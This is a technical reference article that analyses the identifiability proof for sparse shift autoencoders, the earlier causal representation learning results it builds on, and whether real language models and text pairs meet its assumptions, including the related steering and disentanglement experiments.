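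For the SSAE, $\mathbf{M}$ is $\mathbf{L}^{-1}$, which turns the true concept shift into the learned code. Let $N_i$ be the set of concepts with a nonzero weight in latent $i$. In the example, the latent $\delta_1+\delta_2$ has $N_1 = \{1, 2\}$ and the latent $\delta_2$ has $N_2 = \{2\}$.

1. *When is a latent active?* Suppose a pair changes the concepts in $S$. If $N_i$ and $S$ have no concept in common, latent $i$ is zero. If they share at least one, latent $i$ is a weighted sum of continuously varying changes, and the probability that it is exactly zero is zero. So latent $i$ is active if and only if $N_i$ and $S$ overlap, and

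$$\mathbb{E}\|\mathbf{h}\|_0 = \sum_{S\in\mathcal{S}} p(S)\cdot\#\{i : N_i\cap S\neq\emptyset\}.$$

2. *Give each concept its own latent.* The determinant of an invertible matrix is not zero. It is a sum of products, each of which takes one entry from every row and every column, so at least one of these products contains no zero. That product pairs each concept $j$ with a different latent $\sigma(j)$ in which $j$ has a nonzero weight.

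3. *Compare the counts.* Whenever concept $j$ changes, latent $\sigma(j)$ is active. A pair that changes three concepts therefore activates at least three latents, and no code can have a lower average count than the true one. Since the constraint doesn't allow a higher average either, the counts must be equal for every $S$ that occurs. This means that latent $\sigma(j)$ is active only when concept $j$ changes.

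4. *Rule out mixing.* Suppose that latent $\sigma(j)$ also gave weight to another concept $k$. By Assumption 4, some pairs change $k$ but not $j$. The latent would be active in those pairs, which contradicts step 3. So each latent contains exactly one concept.

Proposition 2 now follows. Set $\beta$ to the true average number of changed concepts, $\mathbb{E}\|\boldsymbol{\delta}^c_V\|_0$. The true code satisfies this constraint with zero error, so every optimal solution must also have zero error. Proposition 1 then gives $\mathbf{h} = \mathbf{L}^{-1}\boldsymbol{\delta}^c_V$ for some invertible $\mathbf{L}$, and the lemma shows that $\mathbf{L}^{-1}$ only reorders and rescales. The decoder is therefore

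$$\mathbf{W}_d = \mathbf{A}_V\mathbf{D}\mathbf{P},$$

where the diagonal matrix $\mathbf{D}$ rescales the directions and the permutation matrix $\mathbf{P}$ reorders them.

The published proof treats the encoder and decoder as matrices, although an SSAE also learns offsets. The argument still works with offsets if at least two concepts vary. A nonzero offset in a latent would keep it active in practically every pair, including those where its concept doesn't change, which step 3 rules out. If only one concept varies and it changes in every pair, an offset doesn't increase the number of active latents, so the sparsity constraint can't remove it.

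### How much room does the constraint leave?

The argument also gives a minimum for how many extra latents a mixed code needs on average. If the latent for concept $j$ also contains concept $k$, the average count rises by at least the probability that $k$ changes while $j$ does not. In the example, formality changes alone in a third of the pairs, so mixing it into the sentiment latent raises the average from 4/3 to 5/3.

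$\beta$ need not be exactly right. Any value from 4/3 up to but not including 5/3 still excludes every mixed code in the example. Below 4/3, no code could reconstruct all the shifts, and the proposition would not cover the best compromise. At 5/3 or above, mixed codes become acceptable.

The difference in sparsity between separated and mixed latents shrinks as concepts change together more often. If formality changed without sentiment in only 1% of pairs, mixing it into the sentiment latent would add just 0.01 active latents on average. With unlimited data and an exact constraint, that difference is enough to rule the mixture out, but a real training run with a few hundred pairs could easily miss it. The theorem therefore allows strongly correlated concepts but doesn't guarantee that they are easy to separate.

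### From the decoder to steering vectors

Once the decoder has the form $\mathbf{A}_V\mathbf{D}\mathbf{P}$, each of its columns is a multiple of one concept direction. Let $\pi(k)$ be the concept that belongs to column $k$, and let $\lambda$ be the scaling factor. Adding the column to the activation of any text gives

$$\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{W}_d\mathbf{e}_k = \mathbf{A}\mathbf{c} + \lambda\mathbf{a}_{\pi(k)} = \mathbf{A}(\mathbf{c} + \lambda\mathbf{e}_{\pi(k)}).$$

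The result is the activation that the model would have if only concept $\pi(k)$ had changed, by $\lambda$. Concepts outside $V$ also keep their values, even though the SSAE never learns their directions, because the column contains none of those directions. The text doesn't have to resemble the training pairs, since under the linear representation hypothesis the same vector changes the concept in any text.

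In the example, a decoder with columns of length 1 contains (1, 0, 0) and (0.71, 0.71, 0), each possibly with the opposite sign. Adding the column (0.71, 0.71, 0) makes a text more formal by 0.71 without changing its sentiment.

### Why the directions need not be nearly perpendicular

None of these steps uses the angles between directions. Assumption 2 only requires that no direction is a weighted sum of the others, so two directions can be 45 degrees apart as well as 90. Classical dictionary learning is stricter about angles. The two directions in the example have a coherence of 0.71, at which the simple coherence condition guarantees unique codes only when one latent is active, but two are active in a third of the pairs.

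Joshi and colleagues present this as a way around the geometric conditions of dictionary learning, such as the restricted isometry property, because their proof restricts how the data arise rather than the dictionary. That is fair, but much of the difference comes from the number of directions. Linearly independent directions allow only one code for each shift, whatever the angles between them, so geometric conditions are unnecessary. The theorem therefore replaces a condition on angles with one on the number of varying concepts, and adds a condition on how those concepts change.

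The angles do matter when the reconstruction isn't exact. Suppose the directions were (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0.01, 0). They are linearly independent, so the theorem applies. But the encoder can tell them apart only by the second entry of the shift, which it has to multiply by 100 to estimate the change in formality. An error of 0.01 in that entry would change the estimate by 1.

### Where the proof comes from

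The ideas behind the proof come from causal representation learning, where researchers try to recover the variables underlying raw data such as images and to prove when this is possible. They had already studied pairs of observations that differ in a few variables, but usually with pictures of objects rather than language model activations.

The model of how pairs arise follows *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020), which considers two images that share some factors and differ in the rest, such as two frames of a video in which a robot arm has moved one joint and the background has changed colour. Its theorem assumes that the factors are independent and continuous, and that a smooth, invertible function turns them into images. The number of factors that change must be known and the same in every pair, but which factors change can be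 unknown and can vary. For each factor, there must also be some chance that it is the only one that stays the same in both of two randomly chosen pairs.

Under these conditions, every model that matches the distribution of the pairs has one latent per factor, up to order and an invertible function of each factor. This avoided the impossibility result for single images that Locatello and other colleagues had published a year earlier. The theorem is more general than the SSAE proof in that the function from factors to images can be nonlinear, but it requires independent factors, and concepts in text are often correlated.

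Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2022), in *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations*, dropped the independence assumption. In their setting, an agent applies the same unknown set of changes to every scene, for example by moving one of several balls. The learner guesses a vector for each change and trains an encoder so that

$$f(\tilde{\mathbf{x}}) = f(\mathbf{x}) + \boldsymbol{\delta}',$$

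where $\mathbf{x}$ and $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}$ are the images before and after the change and $\boldsymbol{\delta}'$ is the guess. The function from variables to images may again be curved, and the variables can have any continuous distribution that covers the whole space.

Their results resemble the two steps of the SSAE proof. If the changes span the whole space, the encoder recovers the variables up to an invertible linear map and an offset. If each change affects only one variable, and so does each change the learner guesses, the encoder recovers them up to order, scale and an offset. In tests with images of two to four balls, the MCC was above 0.97 when each change moved one ball along one axis.

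Ahuja and colleagues also covered changes that affect several variables at once. If each change moves one ball both horizontally and vertically, the encoder can separate the balls but not the two coordinates of each ball. Overlapping groups help. With four variables and changes that affect {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} and {4, 1}, each variable is the only one that two of the groups share, so the encoder can recover all four. However, the learner must know which changes affect the same group.

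Both of these earlier papers on pairs allow several variables to change, so Joshi and colleagues' focus on shifts in several concepts sets their work apart less than they suggest. The more important difference is that an SSAE doesn't need a fixed number of changes per pair or groups of pairs that change the same concepts, although the exact theorem does require knowing the average number of changes.

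### From supervised tasks to missing variables

Lachapelle and colleagues developed the counting argument for a problem without pairs. A learner trains on many prediction tasks, each depending on only a few features of the input. One task might depend on the colour and size of an object, and another on its shape and position. The learner gets labels for every task but no information about which features each task depends on.

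If the learned features are mixtures of the true ones, tasks need more of them on average. If $\mathbf{W}$ contains the true weights of a task and $\mathbf{L}$ is the unknown mixing matrix, the weights on the learned features are $\mathbf{W}\mathbf{L}$, which has on average more nonzero columns than $\mathbf{W}$ unless $\mathbf{L}$ only reorders and rescales the features. The task weights correspond to the concept shifts in an SSAE. The theorem assumes infinitely many tasks, and its conditions on which features the tasks use and how their weights vary became Assumption 4. Its condition on the weights is slightly weaker than requiring a density, since it only rules out weighted sums that are exactly zero with positive probability.

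The features don't have to be statistically independent, which is useful for text. When Lachapelle and colleagues tested this on images of simple 3D objects, their method with a sparsity penalty separated even strongly correlated factors. Linear ICA, which assumes independence, did much worse.

The closest earlier result to Proposition 2 is a theorem by Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *A Sparsity Principle for Partially Observable Causal Representation Learning*. Their example is a camera that photographs a car park on different days. The variables are the positions of the cars, and the variables of any absent cars are set to zero. The photographs are not paired. If the map from variables to images is linear and injective, a model that reconstructs the images perfectly, with a code at least as sparse as the true variables, recovers those variables up to order and scale. The cars' positions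 may influence one another and may also affect which cars are visible.

The linear map is essential. Xu and colleagues construct a curved map for which the same constraint fails. With two variables, it simplifies to

$$x_1 = 2\sinh\!\left(\tfrac{z_1}{\sqrt2}\right)\cosh\!\left(\tfrac{z_2}{\sqrt2}\right), \qquad x_2 = 2\sinh\!\left(\tfrac{z_2}{\sqrt2}\right)\cosh\!\left(\tfrac{z_1}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

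Since $\sinh$ is zero only at zero and $\cosh$ is never zero, $x_1$ is zero exactly when $z_1$ is, and likewise for $x_2$ and $z_2$. A code that copies $x_1$ and $x_2$ is therefore as sparse as the true one and reconstructs the data perfectly. Yet each of its latents depends on both variables, and counting active latents can't detect this mixing. The SSAE proof thus needs the linear representation hypothesis for the sparsity step as well as for the subtraction.

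Xu and colleagues also proved a result for maps made of linear pieces. It requires the variables to be Gaussian and the learner to have information about which images are missing the same variables.

### Concepts from filtered datasets

Two other papers apply identifiability theory to language models but use a different signal. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) starts with a general dataset and several filtered ones, such as images of all kinds of objects and images of only dark red objects. It defines a concept by a vector $\mathbf{a}$ in a representation space, and the concept's value for an input with representation $\mathbf{z}$ is the inner product $\langle\mathbf{a},\mathbf{z}\rangle$. The filtering may be noisy, and the map from representations to data may be nonlinear.

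Under mild conditions, $n + 2$ datasets are enough to identify $n$ basic concepts, even if the representation has far more than $n$ dimensions. The values of the concepts are then known up to order, scale and an offset. Their vectors are known only up to an invertible linear map of the representation space, because nobody observes that space directly. Joshi and colleagues compare this result to their Proposition 1.

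A vector that measures a concept is also not necessarily the vector that changes only that concept. In the example with sentiment and formality, the inner product with (0, 1, 0) gives the change in formality exactly. But adding (0, 1, 0) changes sentiment too, and the vector that changes only formality is (1, 1, 0). Rajendran and colleagues did apply their ideas to steering, by replacing the usual steering vector with a steering matrix, which lets the change depend on the activation. They report that this made LLaMA, a language model from Meta, more truthful on TruthfulQA. Their theory requires knowing which examples belong to which filtered dataset, whereas an SSAE can be trained on pairs that aren't labeled with what changed.

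### Concepts from the model's behaviour

Goyal and colleagues look only for concepts that affect a chosen behaviour. In one of their examples, a language model predicts from a short biography whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It predicts yes for lawyers and no for painters, but for medium-income occupations the prediction depends on gender. This gives four classes of behaviour, explained by two concepts, occupation and gender.

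A concept is a *causal differentiating concept* for two classes if it is the only concept that, when changed alone, can move some inputs from one class to the other. Goyal and colleagues assume that every concept is a causal differentiating concept for some pair of classes. They also assume that the logarithm of each class's probability is linear in the concepts, apart from a shared normalising term. This linearity identifies the concepts up to a linear map and an offset. The assumption about pairs of classes then identifies them up to order and scale, by a proof adapted from Ahuja and colleagues.

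Training combines predicting the behaviour class with searching for inputs from two classes whose codes differ in only one entry. In a synthetic test with two concepts and a linear map to the data, the method had an MCC of 0.99, compared with 0.76 for an ordinary autoencoder. It needs no concept labels, but someone has to define the behaviour classes or obtain them by clustering the model's output probabilities. It also learns only an encoder from activations to concepts, so it has no decoder columns to use as steering vectors, which is the difference that Joshi and colleagues emphasise.

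### What the SSAE paper adds

Most of the mathematics in the SSAE proof comes from earlier work, as Joshi and colleagues say. Once the unchanged concepts cancel, an activation shift is an injective linear function of a vector with many zeros, which is almost exactly the setting of Xu and colleagues. The concepts that stay the same within a pair correspond to the cars missing from a photograph. Sébastien Lachapelle co-wrote the papers on the task-based proof, the theorem about missing variables and the SSAE.

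Joshi and colleagues' new step is to subtract one activation in a pair from the other. The theorem of Xu and colleagues could apply to single activations only if the model had no more concepts than dimensions, which superposition makes unlikely. With differences, this limit applies only to the concepts that vary within pairs, and Joshi and colleagues can choose the pairs to keep that number small. They also connect the result to steering.

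## Do real texts and language models meet the theorem's assumptions?

Real texts and language models meet the assumptions only in part, and how well depends largely on the text pairs. Whoever collects the texts can influence how many concepts vary, whether they change separately and by how much. Linearity is a property of the language model, so careful data collection can't ensure it.

### Linearity

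Joshi and colleagues take activations from the final layer partly because the theoretical case for linearity is strongest there. A language model compares the final activation $f(x)$ of a text $x$ with a vector $g(y)$ for each possible next token $y$, and the log-odds of two tokens are

$$\log\frac{p(y_1\mid x)}{p(y_0\mid x)} = f(x)^\top\big(g(y_1)-g(y_0)\big).$$

The model's preference for "she" over "he" is therefore an exactly linear function of the final activation, whatever happens in earlier layers.

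*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem of Roeder and colleagues to models whose activations have different numbers of dimensions. It then proves that, under some further conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all models with the same next-token probabilities or in none. For example, if a linear formula applied to a text's activation predicts how one model would answer the added question "Is the text written in English?", then the other models have such a formula too.

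This could explain why a linear property is widespread, but not why it exists. Marconato and colleagues leave open "why and how linear properties emerge, if they do at all". Their framework also has no concept variables, so it can't show that an activation is a sum of concept directions. Other theorists have derived linear structure from assumptions about how text arises. But *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) points out that those proofs also cover only the final layer.

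Experiments support linearity for many concepts and contradict it for some. The survey's successful examples include gender, sentiment, truthfulness and translation. The result can depend on how researchers define a concept. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes for black and white stones were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99%. In two language models, researchers also found linear representations of relations whose terms often occur together, such as country and capital, but not of those whose terms occur together less often, such as company and chief executive.

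*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim that all features are linear "almost certainly false", but accepts that directions approximate some features. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is really several related hypotheses.

Much of the evidence comes from probes, which don't test exactly what an SSAE needs. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish linear representation, where activations are sums of concept directions, from linear accessibility, where a linear probe can read each concept. For example, if a model stores a concept with value $c$ as $(c, c^2)$, a probe can read $c$ perfectly from the first entry. But raising $c$ from 0 to 1 adds (1, 1) and raising it from 1 to 2 adds (1, 3), so no single steering vector exists.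 Joshi and colleagues nevertheless treat evidence from probes and from added vectors as interchangeable. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, probes detected their own concepts accurately and stayed at chance on the others, which is good evidence of linear accessibility but only indirect evidence of linear representation.

The best-known counterexample is the days of the week. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) clustered the directions in SAE dictionaries and found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days in calendar order around a circle. The shift to the next day therefore has no single direction. If the seven days are evenly spaced, the step from Monday to Tuesday points 154 degrees away from the step from Thursday to Friday.

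Engels and colleagues stress that the circle still lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace. An SSAE could therefore represent the weekday with two latents. But the 21 possible changes between two days point along seven different lines, and any two of these lines could serve as the columns. Whichever two are chosen, 6 of the changes activate one latent and the other 15 activate two. If all changes are equally common, sparsity can't single out one pair of directions.

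A newer study of the weekday circle gives subtraction more support. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) took about 50,000 web excerpts ending in a weekday and replaced the day with each of the other six. Changing the context shifted all seven activations together but didn't rotate the circle. This fits the SSAE's requirement that a given change adds the same vector in any context. In a separate test with clock times, the main direction for the hour was 88 degrees from the plane of the weekdays, so the model's representations of the two concepts barely overlapped.

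The proof also works with less than full linearity. Suppose that

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathbf{A}_V\mathbf{c}_V + u(\mathbf{c}_{\bar V}),$$

where $u$ can be any function of the concepts that stay fixed within pairs. Subtraction removes $u$, so weekdays may lie on a circle as long as both texts in a pair mention the same day. The proof does fail if concepts interact, for example if a change from polite to rude adds one vector in English and another in French.

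### Enough dimensions

The theorem assumes that the number of varying concepts does not exceed the number of dimensions in the activation. Joshi and colleagues consider this realistic because activations have thousands of dimensions, and it is realistic for a controlled dataset. For example, the four concepts in *From Isolation to Entanglement* have 11 values in total. Each concept needs one fewer direction than it has values, so the four concepts need seven directions.

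But Joshi and colleagues also suggest drawing pairs uniformly from any dataset, such as sentences from Wikipedia, without filtering. The set $V$ then contains every concept that differs between at least one pair of sentences, which is nearly every concept in the corpus. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) notes that researchers usually assume a model encodes far more concepts than it has dimensions. Joshi and colleagues mention "potentially billions of concepts" and conclude that the full matrix $\mathbf{A}$ can't be injective. With uniform pairs, $\mathbf{A}_V$ is almost the full matrix, so the same objection applies.

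When texts are paired at random, the shift can be less sparse than either activation. If two unrelated texts each contain 20 concepts, they may differ in up to 40, and an SSAE then loses its main advantage over a standard SAE.

An affine encoder could still recover some information. Garg and colleagues proved that linear probes can approximately read $m$ concepts, with at most $k$ active, from about $k^2\log m$ dimensions, up to a factor that depends on the permitted error. A nonlinear method needs only about $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions. For a shift, $k$ is the number of concepts that change. If 40 concepts change by 1 each and their directions are random in 2,304 dimensions, interference typically adds an error of about $\sqrt{40/2304}$, or 0.13, to each reading. That may be tolerable for detection, but the theorem no longer applies. An SSAE with 2,304 latents also cannot have a separate column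 for each of a million concepts.

The natural remedy is to choose pairs that share most of their content, such as translations, edited versions or answers to the same question. This requires some of the work that the method was meant to avoid, but less than finding pairs that differ in a single concept. Joshi and colleagues' experiments used existing contrastive pairs and controlled word lists, so they don't show that uniform pairing works.

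The concept directions must also be linearly independent, so having more dimensions than concepts isn't enough. The directions in CAT(135,3) are dependent if each possible change counts as a separate concept, as its name implies. Changing green to pink and then pink to blue must have the same result as changing green to blue, so the green-to-blue direction is the sum of the other two. Ten colours have 45 possible changes but at most nine independent directions. With three such attributes, the 135 directions span at most 27 dimensions, so $\mathbf{A}_V$ is not injective even though 135 is far below the 2,304 activation dimensions.

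Measuring each colour from a reference colour describes the same data with 27 concepts. With green as the reference, a change from green to pink uses one latent and a change from pink to blue uses two. But if all changes are equally common, any of the ten colours works equally well as the reference, so sparsity again does not determine which one to use.

### Concepts that change separately

Every varying concept must stay fixed in some pairs, and those pairs must between them vary all the others. Suppose that concept 1 is language and concept 2 is formality, and that formality changes only in pairs where language changes too. This could happen if the data consist of translations, some of which are more formal than the original. For any number $t$,

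$$\delta_1\mathbf{a}_1 + \delta_2\mathbf{a}_2 = (\delta_1 - t\delta_2)\,\mathbf{a}_1 + \delta_2\,(\mathbf{a}_2 + t\,\mathbf{a}_1).$$

The right-hand side is a code with the columns $\mathbf{a}_1$ and $\mathbf{a}_2 + t\mathbf{a}_1$. When only language changes, $\delta_2$ is zero and one latent is active. When both language and formality change by continuously varying amounts, two are active. The true code has the same number of active latents in each case, so every value of $t$ satisfies the sparsity constraint, and the learned direction for formality can include any multiple of the French direction $\mathbf{a}_1$.

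The direction for language and the latent that measures formality are still correct, however. More generally, the counting argument implies that the latent for concept $j$ can contain concept $k$ only if $k$ never changes without $j$. One badly covered concept therefore doesn't make the directions of unrelated ones incorrect.

In a corpus of varied texts, almost any two concepts probably change separately in some pairs of texts, so pairing texts at random makes this assumption easier to meet but the previous one harder. Users can't check the assumption directly because it covers concepts that nobody has labelled or thought of.

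*From Isolation to Entanglement* made two concepts, positive sentiment and the science domain, harder to separate by gradually increasing their correlation in the training data. The SSAE's MCC stayed level all the way to a correlation of 1. The paper says the theory predicts this. The theory covers high correlations but not a correlation of exactly 1, where neither concept ever changes alone, so the score there needs another explanation.

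### Changes of varying size

The theorem also requires the sizes of the changes to vary continuously. Without this, the true directions may not be the sparsest. In an example made for this reference, a third of the pairs change only concept 1, a third only concept 2 and a third both. This matches the earlier example with continuous sizes, except that every change now has size exactly 1. The table shows the codes for two choices of directions.

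| What changes | Code with $\mathbf{a}_1$ and $\mathbf{a}_2$ | Code with $\mathbf{a}_1$ and $\mathbf{a}_1+\mathbf{a}_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 only | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Concept 2 only | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Both | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Average number of active latents | 4/3 | 4/3 |

Both codes reconstruct every shift exactly and use 4/3 latents on average, so sparsity doesn't favor either one. When both concepts change, the wrong code needs only one latent instead of two, because the two changes then always combine into the same vector.

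If the groups have different sizes, the wrong code can even have fewer active latents on average than the true code. The difference, wrong minus true, is the share of pairs that change only concept 2 minus the share that change both. With 20% of pairs in each single-concept group and 60% in the joint group, the true code averages 1.6 active latents and the wrong one 1.2. The theorem's tolerance for concepts that change together in 99% of pairs therefore depends on the changes varying continuously in size.

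Many contrasts that interest researchers, such as masculine and feminine, active and passive, or true and false, resemble this example. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that shifts that take finitely many values violate the assumption. When they test the method on synthetic data, they avoid the problem by drawing the changes from a uniform distribution. But BINARY(2,2) has the same three equal groups as the table.

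Variation in size or sign removes the tie if the two changes vary relative to each other. If half of the joint pairs in the table had the shift $\mathbf{a}_1 - \mathbf{a}_2$ instead, the wrong code would need two latents for those pairs and its average would rise to 3/2. The sample pairs for BINARY don't have this variation. "Taureau" to "Cow" and "Duc" to "Duchess" go from masculine to feminine and from French to English, while "Widow" to "Veuf" and "Hen" to "Coq" reverse both changes. In concept terms, all four shifts lie on a single line, so a column along that line could represent each of them with one latent.

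Real activations vary more than these labels suggest. The change from "brother" to "sister" is unlikely to be exactly the same size inside a model as the change from "bull" to "cow", and sentiment comes in degrees. In the weekday study, Gupta and colleagues found that activations from natural text form seven separate clusters, with little in between. But when a prompt expressed uncertainty about the day, the activation mainly moved along the line through one day's cluster. Differences in a model's confidence might therefore provide some of the variation in size that the text lacks.

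### Two meanings of "correlated"

Joshi and colleagues present SSAEs as a way to recover correlated concepts, but they use "correlated" both for concepts that tend to change together and for concepts whose directions lie close together.

| | Concepts that change together | Directions that lie close together |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on | the pairs of texts | the language model |
| The theorem fails if | one concept never changes without the other | one direction is a weighted sum of others |
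| Difficulty before that point | mixed codes are almost as sparse as the true one | the encoder amplifies small errors |
| What a user can do | collect pairs that separate the concepts | try another layer or model |

CORR(2,1), Joshi and colleagues' dataset for correlated concepts, tests the second kind. Its two concepts are the changes from English to French and from English to German. Each pair contains only one of these changes, so they never occur together, but their directions probably share a component because both lead away from English. If the three languages were equally far apart, the angle between the two directions would be 60 degrees, which is a cosine similarity of 0.5.

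Joshi and colleagues say that this dataset violates the classical conditions on dictionaries. But when each code has one active latent, the simple coherence condition guarantees uniqueness as long as no two directions are parallel. Success on CORR therefore wouldn't show that SSAEs work when that condition fails. *From Isolation to Entanglement* tests the first kind of correlation, so results on the two datasets support different claims.

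Concepts can be read accurately even when their directions are close. Garg and colleagues show that accuracy depends on each concept's direction being nearly perpendicular to the probes for the other concepts, not to their directions. In the earlier example, where sentiment is at (1, 0, 0) and formality is at (1, 1, 0), the probes (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0) separate the two perfectly. The sentiment probe has length 1.41, so it amplifies noise by that factor. For two directions of length 1 at an angle $\theta$, the factor is $1/\sin\theta$, which is 1.41 at 45 degrees and 11.5 at 5 degrees.

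It is unclear whether concepts that occur together also tend to have similar directions. Some researchers have reported that concepts that can vary separately have perpendicular directions. But Lee and colleagues note that this evidence is weaker than it seemed, because even random directions are nearly perpendicular in a high-dimensional space.

### Width, sparsity budget and the L1 constraint

The theorem also assumes a code with exactly $|V|$ latents, exact reconstruction, and a limit on the number of active latents set to the right budget $\beta$. Joshi and colleagues instead limit the average absolute value per latent. Selecting for agreement between training runs gave a limit of 0.1 for LANG(1,1) and 0.2 for BINARY(2,2). These limits aren't estimates of $\beta$, which would be 1 and 4/3 active latents for these datasets.

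The exact width is the least worrying of these differences. If a wider code reconstructs every shift and meets the theorem's budget, some $|V|$ of its latents must already determine the concept shift, and by the counting argument these use up the whole budget. All other latents must stay at zero, so the proof extends to wider codes. It does not extend to them under the L1 constraint, because two latents with the same decoder column can split a change of 1 into 0.5 and 0.5 without increasing the L1 norm.

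An encoder and decoder with as many latents as the activation has dimensions can copy any vector exactly, whether or not activations are linear in the concepts. The near-zero reconstruction errors that Joshi and colleagues report therefore don't show whether this linearity holds or how many concepts vary. The layer normalisation after the encoder also departs from the theorem, because it makes the encoder nonlinear.

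Replacing the count of active latents with the sum of their absolute values matters more, and it can help or hurt. It helps in the example with fixed sizes. If $\mathbf{a}_1$ and $\mathbf{a}_2$ are perpendicular and all columns have length 1, the average sum is 1.33 for the true code and 1.61 for the wrong one, which breaks the tie in favour of the true code.

A variation on the sentiment and formality example shows the opposite. The directions are again (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and the three groups of pairs are the same size. The sizes of the changes are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, but whenever both concepts change, one rises and the other falls. These pairs satisfy all four assumptions of the theorem. The table compares the true code with the mixed code whose columns are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), again with all columns scaled to length 1.

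| What changes | Average sum, true code | Average sum, mixed code |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment only | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Formality only | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Both, in opposite directions | 1.21 | 0.83 |
| All pairs | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The mixed code has more active latents than the true code, 5/3 on average compared with 4/3. Its L1 norm is smaller, however, because its first latent contains the sum of the two changes, which partly cancel when they have opposite signs. Any L1 limit loose enough for the true code therefore also admits the mixed code, and a limit of 0.79 admits only the mixed code.

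## Does an identified direction change only its own concept?

If the linear representation hypothesis held exactly, an identified direction would change only its own concept. The hypothesis holds only partly for language models, so whether a direction does this must be tested separately.

An identified direction may also be nameable, meaning that a person can say what it stands for, or selective, meaning that adding it changes only one concept. A direction with one of these three properties may lack another. For example, a method might correctly recover a direction for some regularity of text that nobody has a word for. A latent that is active only on positive sentences is easy to name, but adding its column may also push the text towards the past tense.

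Joshi and colleagues tested steering by measuring how close steered activations came to a target and by counting gendered pronouns. Neither measure directly shows what else changed in the text. *From Isolation to Entanglement*, which Aaron Mueller, Andrew Lee and colleagues posted in December 2025, tests several concepts at once. Shruti Joshi and Dhanya Sridhar worked on both this paper and the SSAE paper, so the later paper is not a fully independent check.

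### A test with four known concepts

Mueller and colleagues used a grammar to generate sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and domain. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. The correlation between positive sentiment and the science domain ranged up to a nominal 1 in the training data, but the two were uncorrelated in the 1,007 test sentences.

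They trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B: SSAEs, ReLU SAEs, TopK SAEs and SpADE, which activates latents according to their distance from the input. They compared these with publicly available SAEs and with linear probes, which were trained using the labels.

The MCC of SSAEs stayed level as the correlation rose, and they had the best or nearly the best score among the autoencoders. TopK SAEs also did well, although they were weaker on positive sentiment. SSAEs beat the public SAEs on Pythia-70M but not on Gemma-2-2B. Probes were clearly better than every autoencoder up to a correlation of 0.9, where their performance dropped sharply. A probe is therefore the better choice for someone who has labels and already knows which concepts to look for, unless the concepts almost always occur together. Correlating the past tense with the passive voice instead gave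 similar results, except that the public SAEs were much better at detecting the past tense.

The comparison between autoencoders isn't entirely even, because the SSAEs used the final layer and the newly trained SAEs used a middle one. Mueller and colleagues say that the other autoencoders tended to do worse on the final layer in pilot experiments, so moving them there would probably not have helped. The ReLU SAEs were also barely sparse, with 40% to 50% of their latents active, so beating them is little evidence for the value of shifts, and the comparison with TopK is more informative.

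### Can the concepts still be separated at a correlation of 1?

It is puzzling that the score stays level at a correlation of 1, because the theorem requires pairs in which sentiment and domain change separately. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that no method can separate perfectly correlated concepts without further assumptions.

The dataset's construction may resolve this. According to the paper's appendix, positive sentiment is more common in science sentences, while sentiment is evenly distributed in the other domains. Even in the extreme case where every science sentence is positive, a third of the news sentences are positive too. Each sentence is paired with a random one from the same data, so some pairs differ in sentiment but not domain (a positive and a negative news sentence), and others differ in domain but not sentiment (a positive news sentence and a positive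 science sentence). This part of the theorem's diversity condition therefore holds.

However, this recipe can't produce a correlation of 1. With four equally common domains, the correlation between "science" and "positive" reaches at most 0.58. The data for the higher settings may therefore come from stricter filtering that leaves only science sentences positive. In that case, the two values change together in every pair, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that they can be separated.

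Even then, the MCC might hardly fall. The two labels would be identical in the training data, so the selection would pick the same latent for both. That latent can't match both labels on the test sentences, where they are uncorrelated, but the two labels account for only 2 of the 11 concept values in the average. For an otherwise perfect code, the MCC would drop from 1 to about 0.96. An MCC that stays nearly constant at this setting is therefore weak evidence that an SSAE has separated the two concepts.

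### One concept, many latents

None of the autoencoders came close to a perfect MCC. To find out why, Mueller and colleagues used the DCI-ES scores for disentanglement, completeness, informativeness and explicitness, but left out size. Informativeness measures how accurately a classifier can predict the concepts from the whole code, and explicitness measures how simple that classifier can be.

Disentanglement and completeness depend on how important each latent is for predicting each concept. Let $P_{ij}$ be the share of latent $i$'s importance that goes to concept $j$, and let $Q_{ij}$ be the share of concept $j$'s total importance that comes from latent $i$. Then

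$$D_i = 1 + \sum_j P_{ij}\log P_{ij}, \qquad C_j = 1 + \sum_i Q_{ij}\log Q_{ij},$$

with the logarithms scaled so that both scores run from 0 to 1. A latent that matters for only one concept has a disentanglement of 1. If 90% of its importance goes to sentiment and 10% to tense, with four concepts in total, the score is 0.77. A concept that depends on a single latent has a completeness of 1. If it depends equally on ten latents out of 1,000, its completeness is 0.67.

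All the autoencoders, including SSAEs, had high disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness but relatively low completeness. Most latents tracked a single concept, but each concept was spread over many latents. In a separate test, the researchers trained probes on limited numbers of latents. For most of the autoencoders, the probes improved little beyond about ten latents, but probes on ReLU SAEs were still improving at 50. SSAEs and TopK SAEs gave the best results for any given number of latents.

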